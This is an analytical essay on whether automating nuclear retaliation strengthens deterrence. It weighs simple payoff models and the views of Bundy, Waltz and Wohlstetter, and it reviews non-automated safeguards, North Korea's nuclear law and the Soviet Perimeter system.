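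The two-move game gives a rough estimate of how likely an attacker must think retaliation is to be deterred from a first strike. The attacker gains 10 points if there is no retaliation and loses 100 if there is. If *r* is the chance of retaliation, the expected payoff from attacking is 10(1 − *r*) − 100*r*, or 10 − 110*r*, which is negative when *r* exceeds 1/11, or about 9 percent. An attacker who was sure that human leaders would hold back would therefore still be deterred by a 10 percent chance that a working machine would retaliate. The threshold rises with the gain from a successful attack. If that gain were 100 points instead of 10, the threshold would be 50 percent.

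This calculation makes the problem of proof look less serious, but it also weakens the case for automating retaliation. The attacker's payoff does not depend on whether a person or a computer orders the retaliation. If a 10 percent chance that a machine will fire is enough to deter an attack, so is a 10 percent chance that a surviving president, general or submarine crew will retaliate.

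## Whether uncertain retaliation already deters

If a modest chance of retaliation is already enough to prevent a nuclear attack, a machine that made retaliation nearly certain would add little. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, used the term "existential deterrence" for his view that the mere possibility of nuclear retaliation deters, whatever a government's plans and procedures.

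### What existential deterrence means

Bundy thought strategists badly overestimated how much destruction a leader would accept. *Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence* (Boyd, 2016) quotes him writing in 1969 that leaders would recognize in advance that bringing "even one hydrogen bomb on one city" of their own country was a catastrophic blunder. Bundy said analysts who spoke of "acceptable" damage in the tens of millions of lives lived in an "unreal world". In a later talk he called such analysts "inhuman", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Bundy Discusses Nuclear Weapons*.

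He used the term in "The Bishops and the Bomb", a June 1983 essay in The New York Review of Books. He argued that nobody can know how a nuclear war would go. If each side has many thermonuclear weapons that could survive an attack, each has to fear what the other might do with them. That fear does not depend on declared policies or the details of a war plan.

Minimum deterrence concerns the size of the arsenal. Boyd describes its supporters as thinking that a small force is enough and that each additional warhead adds little. The Indian strategist K. Subrahmanyam set the requirement at one bomb on one city. A state with a small force may still want retaliation to be certain, and scholars describe China's version of the policy as "assured retaliation". Bundy's claim is about the certainty of retaliation and is compatible with a large arsenal.

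Assured destruction, the standard Robert McNamara set for American forces in the 1960s, is more demanding. It required the United States to be able to destroy an attacker's society even after absorbing a first strike, so retaliation had to be certain and overwhelming. In a 1989 essay for The New York Review of Books, Bundy wrote that McNamara had been describing "what could surely happen, not what should be planned."

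Automation would make retaliation more certain without making it larger, so its value depends on how certain retaliation must be to deter an attacker. Stanley Hoffmann, reviewing Bundy's *Danger and Survival* in The New York Review of Books, reports that Bundy favored measures to help nuclear forces survive repeated strikes and remain under command. But Bundy did not think deterrence was as fragile as many strategists feared.

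### How likely retaliation has to be

The 9 percent threshold from the two-move game is one case of a general formula. If an attacker gains *G* when nobody retaliates and loses *C* when somebody does, the expected payoff of attacking is (1 − *r*)*G* − *rC*, where *r* is the chance of retaliation. If *r* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *C*), this is less than the 0 points for not attacking.

| Gain if unanswered (*G*) | Loss if answered (*C*) | Chance of retaliation needed to deter |
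|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 50 | 100 | 33% |
| 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

Howard (2016) presents a similar inequality from the political scientist Susan Martin, which compares the costs of attacking, multiplied by their likelihood, with the benefits, multiplied by theirs. It can therefore account for an attacker's doubt that its strike would achieve anything even if nobody retaliated. If the attacker sees only a 50 percent chance of gaining the 10 points, the threshold in the first row falls from 9 percent to about 5 percent.

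Suppose a government raises the chance of retaliation from 90 to 99 percent. If the attacker gains 10 from an unanswered attack and loses 100 if the victim retaliates, its expected payoff falls from −89 to about −99, so attacking was already a terrible bet. The improvement changes the decision only if the attacker's threshold for being deterred lies between 90 and 99 percent, which means that it values success at least nine times as much as it fears retaliation. It is hard to think of a government that would value success so highly. Raising the chance from 5 to 50 percent is more likely to change the decision, because many plausible thresholds lie in that range.

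The formula assumes that attackers weigh gains and losses in proportion to their likelihood. It also uses the attacker's estimate of *r*, which could be far from the true value.

### Why a small chance might be enough

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that nuclear weapons make *C* so large that leaders become very cautious. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) contrasted the Cuban missile crisis with the Crimean War. Britain and France expected an easy victory over Russia in 1853 and 1854, so they acted hastily on little information. Kennedy and Khrushchev, facing nuclear war, were very careful. "Why fight if you can't win much and might lose everything?" Waltz asked. He added that an attacker can usually presume a country defending its own territory has the stronger will.

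Waltz concluded that the balance of forces stops mattering once no state can be highly confident of disarming the other. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review in The National Interest, quotes his claim that a minimal deterrent "deters as well as a maximal one." Robert Jervis, whose work Waltz drew on, argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that military superiority no longer protects either side when each can destroy the other regardless of who is winning on the battlefield.

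Boyd cites American government spending as evidence of this caution. The government helped install radiation detectors at nearly 500 border crossings and airports in the former Soviet Union, and it put about 1,400 more at its own ports. It invaded Iraq partly out of fear that Saddam Hussein was seeking a bomb. Boyd argues that leaders who go to such lengths to prevent a single nuclear explosion could not sincerely accept even a modest risk of retaliation for a first strike.

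He considers the objection that leaders might accept a risk in a desperate war that they would never accept in peacetime, but finds it hard to believe that they could hold both attitudes. The objection deserves more weight than he gives it, because a leader considering a first strike may think that peace is already lost, while a port official who screens cargo is protecting a tolerable peace.

### Attackers who might accept the risk

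In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, his RAND paper on the second strike, Albert Wohlstetter argued against the idea that deterrence is automatic. The journalist Richard Rovere had claimed that only an insane adventurer would attack a country that had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, even if the attacker had ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere was assuming the bombs would reach the attacker. He put each bomber's chance of surviving the attack at about one in a million, even if the bombers were dispersed and in very strong shelters.

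He listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate the defenses, and destroy its targets despite shelters or evacuation. Automation would mainly help with making and communicating the decision, but it might make safe peacetime operation harder by causing accidents and false alarms.

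The third hurdle, getting a launch order to the weapon, matters most when the order is unlikely to arrive. For illustration, if a weapon has an 80 percent chance of clearing each of the other four wartime hurdles, it has about a 41 percent chance of clearing all four. If a launch order also has an 80 percent chance of reaching it, the chance of retaliation is 33 percent. If the order has only a 20 percent chance of reaching it, the chance of retaliation falls to 8 percent, just below the 9 percent threshold. A machine that raised the chance of an order to 99 percent would raise the chance of retaliation to about 41 percent.

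Only one weapon in a large force has to get past the physical hurdles, but a failure of command could stop all of them at once. For a state with many survivable weapons, the chance of retaliation is therefore close to the chance that someone can send the order. This is a good reason to worry about the command system, but the order doesn't have to be certain to deter an attack. In this example, it only has to be more than 9 percent likely.

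Wohlstetter also warned defenders not to take comfort from their own uncertainty, because the attacker can study their weaknesses and choose when to strike. If the chance of retaliation is usually 60 percent but falls to 5 percent during a botched upgrade or a change of government, the attacker can wait until then. In this account, leaders who fear the unknown, as Bundy described them, are less common than leaders who have studied their opponent.

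Leaders can also misjudge the odds. In 2006 Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modeled an American first strike on China's 20 silo-based intercontinental missiles and put the chance of destroying them all at "well above 95 percent". A president who believed this would see less than a 5 percent chance of retaliation from those missiles. If the gain from attacking is 10, a 5 percent chance of retaliation is too low to deter when the loss would be 100, but more than enough when it would be 1,000. Boyd objects that China could have retaliated later with stored warheads, or with a crude bomb smuggled in by boat.

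Lieber and Press also doubt that the possible loss of one city is enough to deter. They point out that countries often risked more than that when they entered the two world wars. Ward Wilson goes further, citing historians who attribute Japan's surrender in 1945 to the Soviet declaration of war instead of the atomic bombs. If losing two cities did not move Japan's leaders, he argues, the threat of losing cities may not deter either. Boyd replies that this evidence is seven decades old and comes from the leaders of a martial culture. Japan is also a poor test because conventional bombing had already devastated its cities, leaving it with much less to lose than a country at peace.

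Wohlstetter noted that the Soviet Union had recovered from more than 20 million deaths in the Second World War. He thought its leaders might expect a nuclear war to kill considerably fewer people if they prepared well. This makes *C* finite, so deterrence requires a higher chance of retaliation.

The hardest attackers to deter are those who expect disaster if they do nothing. "Deterrence is a matter of comparative risks," Wohlstetter wrote. He imagined Soviet leaders losing a war on their periphery, facing a revolt that might spread to Russia, or fearing an American attack. If holding back costs the attacker *L* points, the threshold rises to (*G* + *L*)/(*G* + *C*). With a gain of 10 and a loss of 100 from retaliation:

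| Cost of not attacking (*L*) | Chance of retaliation needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 50 | 55% |
| 90 | 91% |
| More than 100 | Retaliation cannot deter |

Here, raising the chance of retaliation from 90 to 99 percent could prevent a war, but only if the attacker would lose between 89 and about 99 points by holding back. A less desperate attacker would hold back at 90 percent, and a more desperate one would strike even if retaliation were certain. Bundy accepted that his view did not hold for a country that was in despair or had a good chance of disarming its enemy. He thought the superpowers had carefully avoided driving each other to despair, and that neither had believed it could disarm the other.

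### What the historical record can show

No state has launched a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed rival. That record is consistent with Bundy's view but doesn't prove that fear of retaliation was the reason. NuclearPolicy101's *Deterrence* (2025) points out that showing deterrence worked means proving why something did not happen, and compares this to dividing by zero, which can give "nearly any answer you want."

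Bundy argued from his reading of the Berlin and Cuban crises that the danger of nuclear war restrained Khrushchev more than American superiority did. The Soviet force was much smaller than the American one, but still large enough to make any exchange "an obvious catastrophe" for Americans too. If he was right, a large advantage did not tempt Washington to strike first. But Washington may not have wanted to strike at all. Eisenhower had firmly rejected preventive war, and a crisis is weak evidence of what would deter a leader who has no wish to attack.

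Bundy also conceded that American superiority may have "stiffened American determination" over Berlin and made Kennedy more willing to impose the naval quarantine on Cuba. This supports scholars who think that the balance of forces affects how states bargain in a crisis. It is weaker evidence that the balance affects whether a state attempts a disarming attack.

The Soviet-Chinese border clashes of 1969 are closer to a test of whether a small arsenal deters. China had tested its first bomb only five years earlier, and Moscow warned other countries that it might use nuclear weapons. Both sides then pulled back. But Hoffmann calls the case "very opaque", because the Soviet warnings seem to have been meant to get other governments to pressure China.

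Statistics help only a little in judging whether uncertain retaliation deters. Schwartz and Horowitz cite studies finding that nuclear-armed states are less likely to go to war and that crises involving them are more likely to end without violence. Such studies cannot distinguish a 90 percent chance of retaliation from a 99 percent chance, since nobody has measured either. The absence of nuclear war is also consistent with considerable danger. If the risk had been the same every year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, even an annual risk of almost 4 percent would leave about a 5 percent chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) makes a related point about Waltz's long debate with Scott Sagan over the spread of nuclear weapons, noting that Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once.

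### A small arsenal and one leader

Existential deterrence is easiest to doubt when a country has few weapons, no submarines at sea and a single leader who can order a launch. North Korea is probably the closest real example. Victor Cha, a former White House adviser, once judged that its arsenal did "not come close to a credible nuclear deterrent" because it had not demonstrated a warhead small enough for a missile and able to survive reentry. Boyd replied that North Korea could deliver a bomb by other means, even weeks or months later. His answer works if North Korea loses only its missiles, but it is weaker after decapitation because somebody has to organize the delayed retaliation.

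Suppose an attacker thinks it has a 90 percent chance of killing this leader before any order goes out, and believes that nobody else would fire. It also sees a 50 percent chance that at least one missile would survive and could hit a city. Both the leader and a missile must survive for retaliation to happen, so its chance is 10 percent of 50 percent, or 5 percent. With the usual gain of 10 and loss of 100, the attacker strikes because the expected loss is only 5.

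A dead hand that worked 90 percent of the time after the leader's death would raise the chance of retaliation to roughly 45 percent, well above the threshold. This is the best case for automated retaliation, but it depends on the missiles surviving. If the attacker thought there was only a 5 percent chance that any would survive, the same system would raise the chance of retaliation from 0.5 percent to about 4.5 percent, and the attack would still look worthwhile. Subrahmanyam would presumably object to the assumption that losing a city counts as a loss of only 100 points. At 1,000 points, the original 5 percent chance of retaliation would have been enough to deter the attack.

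A weak state's leader might also survive and choose not to retaliate, because a stronger attacker could hit only military targets and threaten to destroy the cities if the victim responds. South Africa's leaders faced a related problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when they secretly built six bombs. They planned to reveal the weapons in stages and finally threaten to use them on the battlefield, but they never agreed on what to do if the threat failed. Automation would settle that question in advance, but it might lead to the destruction of cities that the leader could have saved.

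In a law adopted in September 2022, North Korea threatened an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. The law does not specify whether a machine or an officer would order the strike.

Such a system could also give a rival a new reason to attack. If the rival fears that the machine has a 10 percent chance of firing by mistake during a crisis, its expected loss from waiting is 10 points, and the threshold rises from 9 to 18 percent. The dead hand in the example, at 45 percent, would still deter. The rival would have to fear a 40 percent chance of an accidental launch before the threshold reached that level. That is a very high figure, but a government that sees a neighbor switch on a poorly tested system in the middle of a crisis may not judge the odds calmly.

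The argument for automation therefore applies best to a state whose weapons would probably survive an attack but whose leadership would not, especially if its ruler will not trust officers with launch authority. It applies poorly to the United States. American submarines would probably survive, so even if retaliation meant a loss of only 100 points, an attacker would need to be about 91 percent sure of blocking every launch order. A loss of 1,000 is more realistic because the submarines can destroy many cities, and the attacker would then need to be 99 percent sure that no president, successor or authorized commander could get an order through.

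An automated American retaliation system could still matter to an attacker who expected war anyway or who believed the American command system would collapse. But an attacker who expected war might strike regardless, and one who expected a collapse would need to be convinced that orders would get through. A protected successor to the president with a working radio could be as convincing as a computer.

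## Ways to assure retaliation without automating the decision

An attacker can prevent retaliation by destroying the weapons, cutting the links that carry orders to them, or killing everyone authorized to give the order. Automating the decision addresses only the last of these. An automated system still needs surviving missiles and working transmitters, so a state that adopts one must still pay for most of the other measures that assure retaliation. O'Brien thought those measures would be enough without automation, and called them affordable and well understood.

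### Weapons that are hard to find

Missile submarines protect the weapons because a submarine on patrol could be anywhere in a large stretch of ocean. It can remain there for weeks after an attack, which gives a president or successor time to find out what happened. But submarines are expensive, and sinking one can destroy many warheads. Getting a message to a crew underwater is also difficult.

Missiles on trucks or trains offer similar protection on land. Russia, China and North Korea have mobile missiles, while the United States keeps its land-based missiles in silos. A launcher that has left its base is hard to target, but it has to travel with a live warhead and guards, and it depends on radio for orders. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) points out that North Korean launchers hiding in remote areas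 could lose touch with their commanders and take no part in retaliation.

### Getting the order through

Seawater blocks most radio signals. Very low frequencies penetrate a short way below the surface, but their waves are at least ten kilometers long, so a transmitter needs a huge antenna. Antennas of that size on land are easy targets, so the United States also transmits from aircraft that trail a long wire. The E-4B, a 747 that serves as a flying command post, carries a 15,000-foot (about 4.6-kilometer) wire for passing the president's orders to submarines, according to *Here's How The E-4B Nightwatch Talks To Submarines* (Cenciotti, 2026).

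Relaying such orders is a main job of the Navy's E-6B Mercury, which the Navy calls Take Charge and Move Out. The Navy accepted the first airframe for the plane's replacement, the E-130J, on October 15, 2026, but contractors still have to install the communications equipment and test it in flight, according to Seapower's *Navy accepts first C-130J-30 for next-generation TACAMO fleet* (2026). Singsit's *Northrop Grumman wins $1.1bn US Navy contract for E-130J test aircraft* (2026) reports that the company received $1.13 billion in November to develop and deliver three test aircraft with initial spares. The Navy plans to field 31 E-130Js, about twice as many aircraft as in the current fleet, according to Aviation Week's *New Report Details E-130J Tacamo Fleet Size, Costs*. A larger fleet could keep more aircraft in the air or spread them over more airfields.

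Airborne command posts can take over if an attack destroys headquarters on the ground. The Air Force has four E-4Bs, all based at Offutt in Nebraska. One normally follows the president abroad, as it did on President Trump's trip to China in November 2026, leaving three for everything else, according to *Why The E-4B Nightwatch Always Shadows Air Force One* (Trevithick, 2026). Like bombers, they are safe only if they take off in time. Offutt is about 1,300 kilometers from the nearest coast, so a missile flying at five times the speed of sound would need roughly 14 minutes to reach it from the sea, compared with six or less for Washington. That might be enough time for a crew on alert to escape.

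The E-4Bs are old, and three entered service in the 1970s. Losey (2024) reported in *Sierra Nevada gears up to build US Air Force 'doomsday' planes* that Sierra Nevada, a defense company, is converting newer 747s to replace them, adding antennas, computers and protection against radiation. The Air Force requested $2.2 billion for the program in fiscal 2027, according to *Bettin' on Armageddon* (2026), a report on American budget documents by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. O'Brien suggested the more modest step of letting the next Air Force One refuel in flight. A few more hours in the air would give the president longer to decide what to do.

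Aircraft can also launch the silo missiles if an attack destroys the underground centers that control them. *UHF Radio Receiver*, a page on a Minuteman history site, explains that an aircraft can radio the launch command directly to an antenna at each silo. An attacker therefore cannot disable the missiles just by killing the crews in those centers.

Redundancy means having many separate links. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command and communications systems, according to Shanahan. Suppose five links each have a 40 percent chance of surviving an attack. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one survives is 92 percent. But an electromagnetic pulse or a shared software flaw could disable several together, which would lower that chance, so five different kinds of link are more reliable than five copies of one. Hardening, such as shielding electronics or burying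 cables, raises each link's own chance of surviving.

### Orders sent by rocket

From 1963 the United States also had a way to broadcast orders if an attack destroyed its command posts on the ground and in the air. The Emergency Rocket Communications System put two radio transmitters on a missile in place of a warhead. Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, asked for the system in September 1961 and tested it in May 1962. An interim version with three launch sites in Nebraska became operational in July 1963, according to FAS's *Emergency Rocket Communications System (ERCS)*. Later versions used Minuteman II missiles.

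The missile flew very high to put as many receivers as possible in its line of sight. Near the top of its path, it released the transmitters, which repeated a prerecorded attack order. The flight lasted about 30 minutes, and the signal could reach forces from Western Europe to the middle of the Pacific, according to Hackaday's *Radio Apocalypse* (2025). The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Emergency Rocket Communications System* lists bombers in flight and ground-based nuclear forces as the recipients. The signal's frequency was too high to penetrate seawater, so it could not reach submerged submarines.

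The rocket broadcast automatically, but national or military leaders had to choose to send the order. The Soviet Perimeter system also uses command rockets, but the rockets alone do not make a system a dead hand. The Air Force retired the American version in 1991.

### Successors and dispersed leaders

This equipment helps only if someone has the authority to use it. Under American law, the vice president is first in line to succeed the president, followed by the speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the members of the cabinet in a fixed order. An attacker who kills the president therefore has to kill or isolate more than a dozen other people to leave the country without a lawful commander.

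Most of the president's successors work in Washington, so one surprise explosion could kill many of them together. Keeping some successors elsewhere reduces this risk at little financial cost, but it separates them from the president and the advisers they would need in a crisis. An enemy might also take a sudden evacuation as a sign that the United States was about to attack. A successor who survives has to learn that everyone higher on the list is dead, and then convince officers of this while communications are failing. This could take hours, and although submarines can wait that long, the missiles in silos may be destroyed by then.

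### Predelegation

Predelegation gives subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, so they can retaliate even if they cannot reach the president or any successor. President Eisenhower signed general guidelines in May 1957 and approved detailed instructions for senior commanders in late 1959. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) first made documentary evidence of this public. William Burr of the Archive later described the main rules, using documents the government had released with fewer redactions.

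| Situation | What a senior commander could do |
|---|---|
| Bombers were approaching, or submarines were about to fire at the United States | Use nuclear weapons against them in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas without consulting the president |
| Soviet strategic forces attacked the United States | Try to consult the president or a successor; if this failed, the head of Strategic Air Command was to order an attack on Soviet territory |
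| Soviet forces attacked American forces overseas | Try to consult; if this failed or catastrophic defeat was near, use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces but not against Soviet territory |

Eisenhower allowed commanders the most freedom where the targets were military and far from civilians, which he considered "a very much less serious matter." He wanted to keep a battle in Europe from automatically becoming a general nuclear war. A February 1957 draft in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* also limited commanders to the necessary weapons and military targets, and required them to report any use to the president immediately.

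The rule for an attack on the United States comes closest to a dead hand, because it covered an attack combined with a loss of contact. Commanders had to "make every effort" to consult the president, as far as this was "consistent with the preservation of" their command. A commander who expected to be dead in ten minutes could therefore cut the effort short. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* also covers a case in which Strategic Air Command could not reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It required authentication, through procedures the president had approved, that a nuclear attack had "in fact occurred", but the instructions for what the commander should do next are censored. The Office of the Historian's parallel *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to warn crewed retaliatory forces that they might be recalled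 before reaching their targets, so part of the retaliation could be stopped for some time after it began.

Eisenhower worried that the authority would spread. At a meeting in December 1958, he insisted that it should not pass to lower-level officers, such as the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe, without specific presidential approval. Some invented numbers illustrate the reason. Suppose each authorized commander has a 30 percent chance of being alive and able to send an order after an attack, and a one in 1,000 chance per year of launching when no launch is justified.

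| Authorized commanders | Chance that at least one can retaliate | Yearly chance of a wrongful launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 66% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 97% | 1% |

The first few commanders provide most of the assurance, but each additional one adds the same amount of risk. If a 9 percent chance of retaliation is enough to deter, as in the two-move game, one commander is enough. The real risk is probably lower in peacetime, when an officer would have to ignore the stated conditions or wrongly believe they had been met. In a crisis, it could rise for all the commanders at once, because the same false alarm might reach all of them while communications were down.

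Kennedy tacitly kept Eisenhower's instructions, and Johnson approved essentially the same ones in March 1964. During that year's election campaign, Johnson denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record. The denial weakened the policy as a deterrent, because a Soviet leader who believed Johnson would have had more reason to think that killing the president could prevent retaliation.

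Predelegation apparently lasted much longer. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, wrote that variants of it existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s and were presumably still in effect when he was writing. He considered it an American counterpart to the Soviet doomsday machine, but one that relied less on technology and more on spreading the power to launch among commanders. The conditions for launching were similar to Perimeter's, namely nuclear explosions on home territory and a loss of contact with national leaders. Blair knew the subject well as a former launch officer, but his article cites no documents for the later decades. Any such authority that exists in 2026 is secret.

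Blair also wrote that the armed forces held all the codes needed to order an all-out attack, although many people believed that only the president could supply them. If he was right, only discipline and procedure prevented senior officers from ordering an unauthorized launch. He wanted the president to revoke any authority to launch without civilian leaders' explicit permission. That would remove one source of wrongful launches but make decapitation more likely to work.

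### Britain's letters of last resort

In Britain the prime minister decides in advance, and people carry out the decision. Each new prime minister writes a letter to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, at least one of which is always on patrol. The letter may order retaliation, forbid it or leave the choice to the commander. It stays sealed in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government. Officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office. O'Brien suggested that American submarines could carry similar letters.

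Lowther and McGiffin also want a leader to choose the response before an attack, but their automated system would carry out that choice within minutes. A British submarine crew can take days to establish that the government is gone, and can refuse to fire. The crew must be able to launch without a code from London, because London may have been destroyed. Britain therefore relies on its officers' discipline to prevent an unauthorized launch, and accepts the risk that a crew cut off by a technical fault will wrongly conclude that the government is gone.

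The letters can deter even though they do not commit Britain to retaliate. An attacker who sees a 50 percent chance that the letter orders retaliation, and an 80 percent chance that the crew would survive and obey, faces a 40 percent chance of retaliation by that estimate, well above the 9 percent threshold. A prime minister who considers retaliation pointless can forbid it and still benefit from the attacker's doubt, as long as nobody leaks the letter. The owner of a machine could get the same benefit only by bluffing about what it would do.

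### North Korea's declared rule

North Korea's 2022 nuclear law threatens automatic retaliation if an attack endangers the command system, but the government has not disclosed how it would carry this out. The law reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for Kim Jong Un, yet the automatic strike is to follow an "operation plan decided in advance", as quoted in Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. Such a plan could be carried out by a computer or by officers with orders to follow it without waiting for Kim. The condition is also broad enough that a conventional attack on a command bunker could meet it even if Kim were still alive.

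North Korea revised its constitution in March 2026 and first officially published the new text in November (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers*). Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and says he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state's nuclear command organization. The Institute for the Study of War's translation of the article contains no requirement to retaliate if Kim is assassinated, although Fox News' *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* had reported such a rule as new in May. The clause Fox News quoted is almost identical to the one in the 2022 law.

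Analysts disagree about how much the article changes. The Institute for the Study of War calls it North Korea's first mention of delegating nuclear command, and thinks it may be a response to South Korean plans for precision strikes on launchers and leaders. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) considers it highly probable that the article only publicizes existing plans, and traces delegation back to the 2022 law. The article suggests that people would carry out at least part of the retaliation. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) describes exercises in which North Korean forces practice authenticating orders, which suggest the same, though neither the article nor the exercises rule out a machine as a backup.

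Delegation is a difficult choice for Kim, who wants absolute control of his armed forces. Delegating now would give officers the power to start a nuclear war, but if he waits for a crisis, a surprise attack could kill him first. Analysts cited in Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use* warned in 2022 that giving lower commanders this authority in a crisis could increase the chance of a catastrophic miscalculation. North Korea had an estimated 60 to 100 nuclear weapons in July 2026, according to Han, and spreading them across more launchers makes central control harder.

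### Two objections to relying on submarines

Submarines survive an attack and can wait for a decision, so they seem to make automated retaliation unnecessary. But an American crew may fire only on a valid order, so an attacker could ignore the boats and go after the leaders, the relay aircraft and the transmitters. This seriously weakens the claim that submarines are enough. Still, the attacker would have to keep every authorized person and every transmitter out of action for as long as the boats could stay at sea. A single surviving aircraft, or a station that engineers repaired a week later, could deliver the order.

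Automation would not solve the communication problem, because a machine in a bunker would have to send its order through the same aircraft and antennas as a human order would. A machine on each submarine would avoid this, but it would have to determine from underwater whether the country had been destroyed, a judgment Britain leaves to the submarine's commander.

Better detection might also make the boats easier to find. Shanahan warns that AI able to locate submarines and mobile launchers reliably could make states doubt their ability to retaliate, which would increase the temptation to strike first. He does not claim that anyone can do this yet. An attacker would need extremely good detection, because a single surviving boat can destroy many cities. If eight boats are at sea and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and sinking each one, its chance of sinking all eight is only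 43 percent. Even at 99 percent per boat, there is nearly an 8 percent chance that at least one survives. That is slightly too low to deter the attacker if it would lose 100 points from retaliation, but far more than enough if it would lose 1,000.

The calculation treats each boat's survival as independent, which makes the fleet look safer than it might be. A new method that finds one submarine would probably find others of the same type. If detection became that good, a machine could help only by launching before the attacker sank the boats. But submarines on patrol rarely transmit, because a signal can reveal their position, so headquarters may not know for some time whether a silent boat has been sunk. Quieter boats, larger patrol areas and attacks on the enemy's sensors would make the fleet harder to find without requiring a launch on such poor evidence.

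### What automation would still add

| What has gone wrong | Remedy that leaves the decision to people | What automation would add |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads are about to hit the silos | Submarines and mobile missiles | Speed, which might save the silo missiles |
| Command posts or radio links have failed | Airborne command posts, hardened and redundant links, orders sent by rocket | Nothing, because the machine needs the links too |
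| The president is dead | Successors and dispersed leaders | An order before a successor has taken charge |
| Nobody in the line of succession can respond | Predelegation or sealed letters | An order if no authorized officer survives, or if the ruler trusts none |
| Leaders or officers survive but refuse to retaliate | None | An order that does not need their consent |

The value of adding a machine depends mainly on how many people a ruler will trust to order retaliation. In the earlier example, the chance of an order is 97 percent with ten authorized commanders. A machine with a 90 percent chance of working after the attack would raise it to 99.7 percent. With only one commander, the same machine would raise the chance from 30 to 93 percent. Both figures for the machine assume that whatever kills the commanders does not also disable it.

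Automation is therefore most attractive to a ruler who fears a coup and will not give any officer the power to launch. But that ruler would still have to trust the people who build, guard and maintain the machine.

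## The Soviet Perimeter system

With Perimeter, the Soviet Union tried to make retaliation certain by combining a deep bunker, orders sent by rocket and launch authority granted in advance. Researchers know more about Perimeter than about any other dead-hand system, but they still disagree about whether a person had to decide to launch.

### Why the Soviet Union wanted it

In the late 1960s, rival Soviet missile designers argued over how to fight a nuclear war. Podvig (2025), a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that a government commission settled the dispute by recommending that the country ride out an attack and then retaliate. According to Podvig, planners also considered launch on warning but rejected it because American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, and Soviet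 radars were too close to home to detect an attack in time.

The designers spent years on the command system that would get orders to the surviving missiles. They wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as unlikely as a large asteroid hitting Earth.

### From activation to launch

Podvig's work gives the fullest public description of the sequence.

1. In peacetime the equipment is physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the early-warning system reports an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff's command center sets up a conference call, which in Soviet times probably had to include the general secretary, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff.
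2. If they agree, they send a "preliminary command". It does not launch anything. It allows launch orders to pass through the communication channels, and it authorizes a reserve command post to issue one under certain conditions.
3. The command centers wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The sensors measure ground shock, light and air pressure, according to Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*. If the leaders are alive, they decide whether to retaliate, and they might choose not to after a single explosion that looked like an accident.
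4. The reserve post may act only if it confirms the explosions and establishes that both the leaders and the General Staff's central command post are gone. Authority then passes to whoever is on duty. A passage from Wired in Gizmodo's *Russia's doomsday machine still activated* suggests that this could be a minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old junior officer.
5. Command rockets take off and broadcast the launch order as they fly over the country. Surviving silo missiles then fire without any action by their crews. Later versions of the system can also reach mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers.

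Podvig uses the name Perimeter only for the command rockets and their radio links, which were one of several backup channels. Most other writers use it for the whole system, which causes some of the disagreement about how automatic Perimeter was.

Sources also differ on who could activate the system. Podvig says the preliminary command required the political leadership. FAS's *Strategic Command and Control* says the General Staff had the launch codes and could start an attack without political permission. If so, the generals could probably have bypassed the first safeguard.

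### The exercise of 13 November 1984

On that day American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart, in what looked like an ordinary test. According to Blair's later reconstruction, the General Staff sent a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a special radio station in the Moscow military district. The message contained part of the code that unlocks the missiles, and it enabled the station to order a launch without further contact.

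In a real war, devices at the station would have checked for nuclear explosions nearby and for a break in communications with the General Staff. In the exercise, no bombs had gone off and the General Staff was intact, so the testers must have simulated these conditions or skipped the checks.

The station then sent the launch order to an SS-20 missile fitted out as a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order from space. One SS-18 left its silo and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. Smith writes in *Russia's Doomsday Machine was real* that an SS-18 could carry eight warheads, each about fifty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Smith adds that analysts recognized the launches as the system's first operational test only after the Cold War had begun to thaw.

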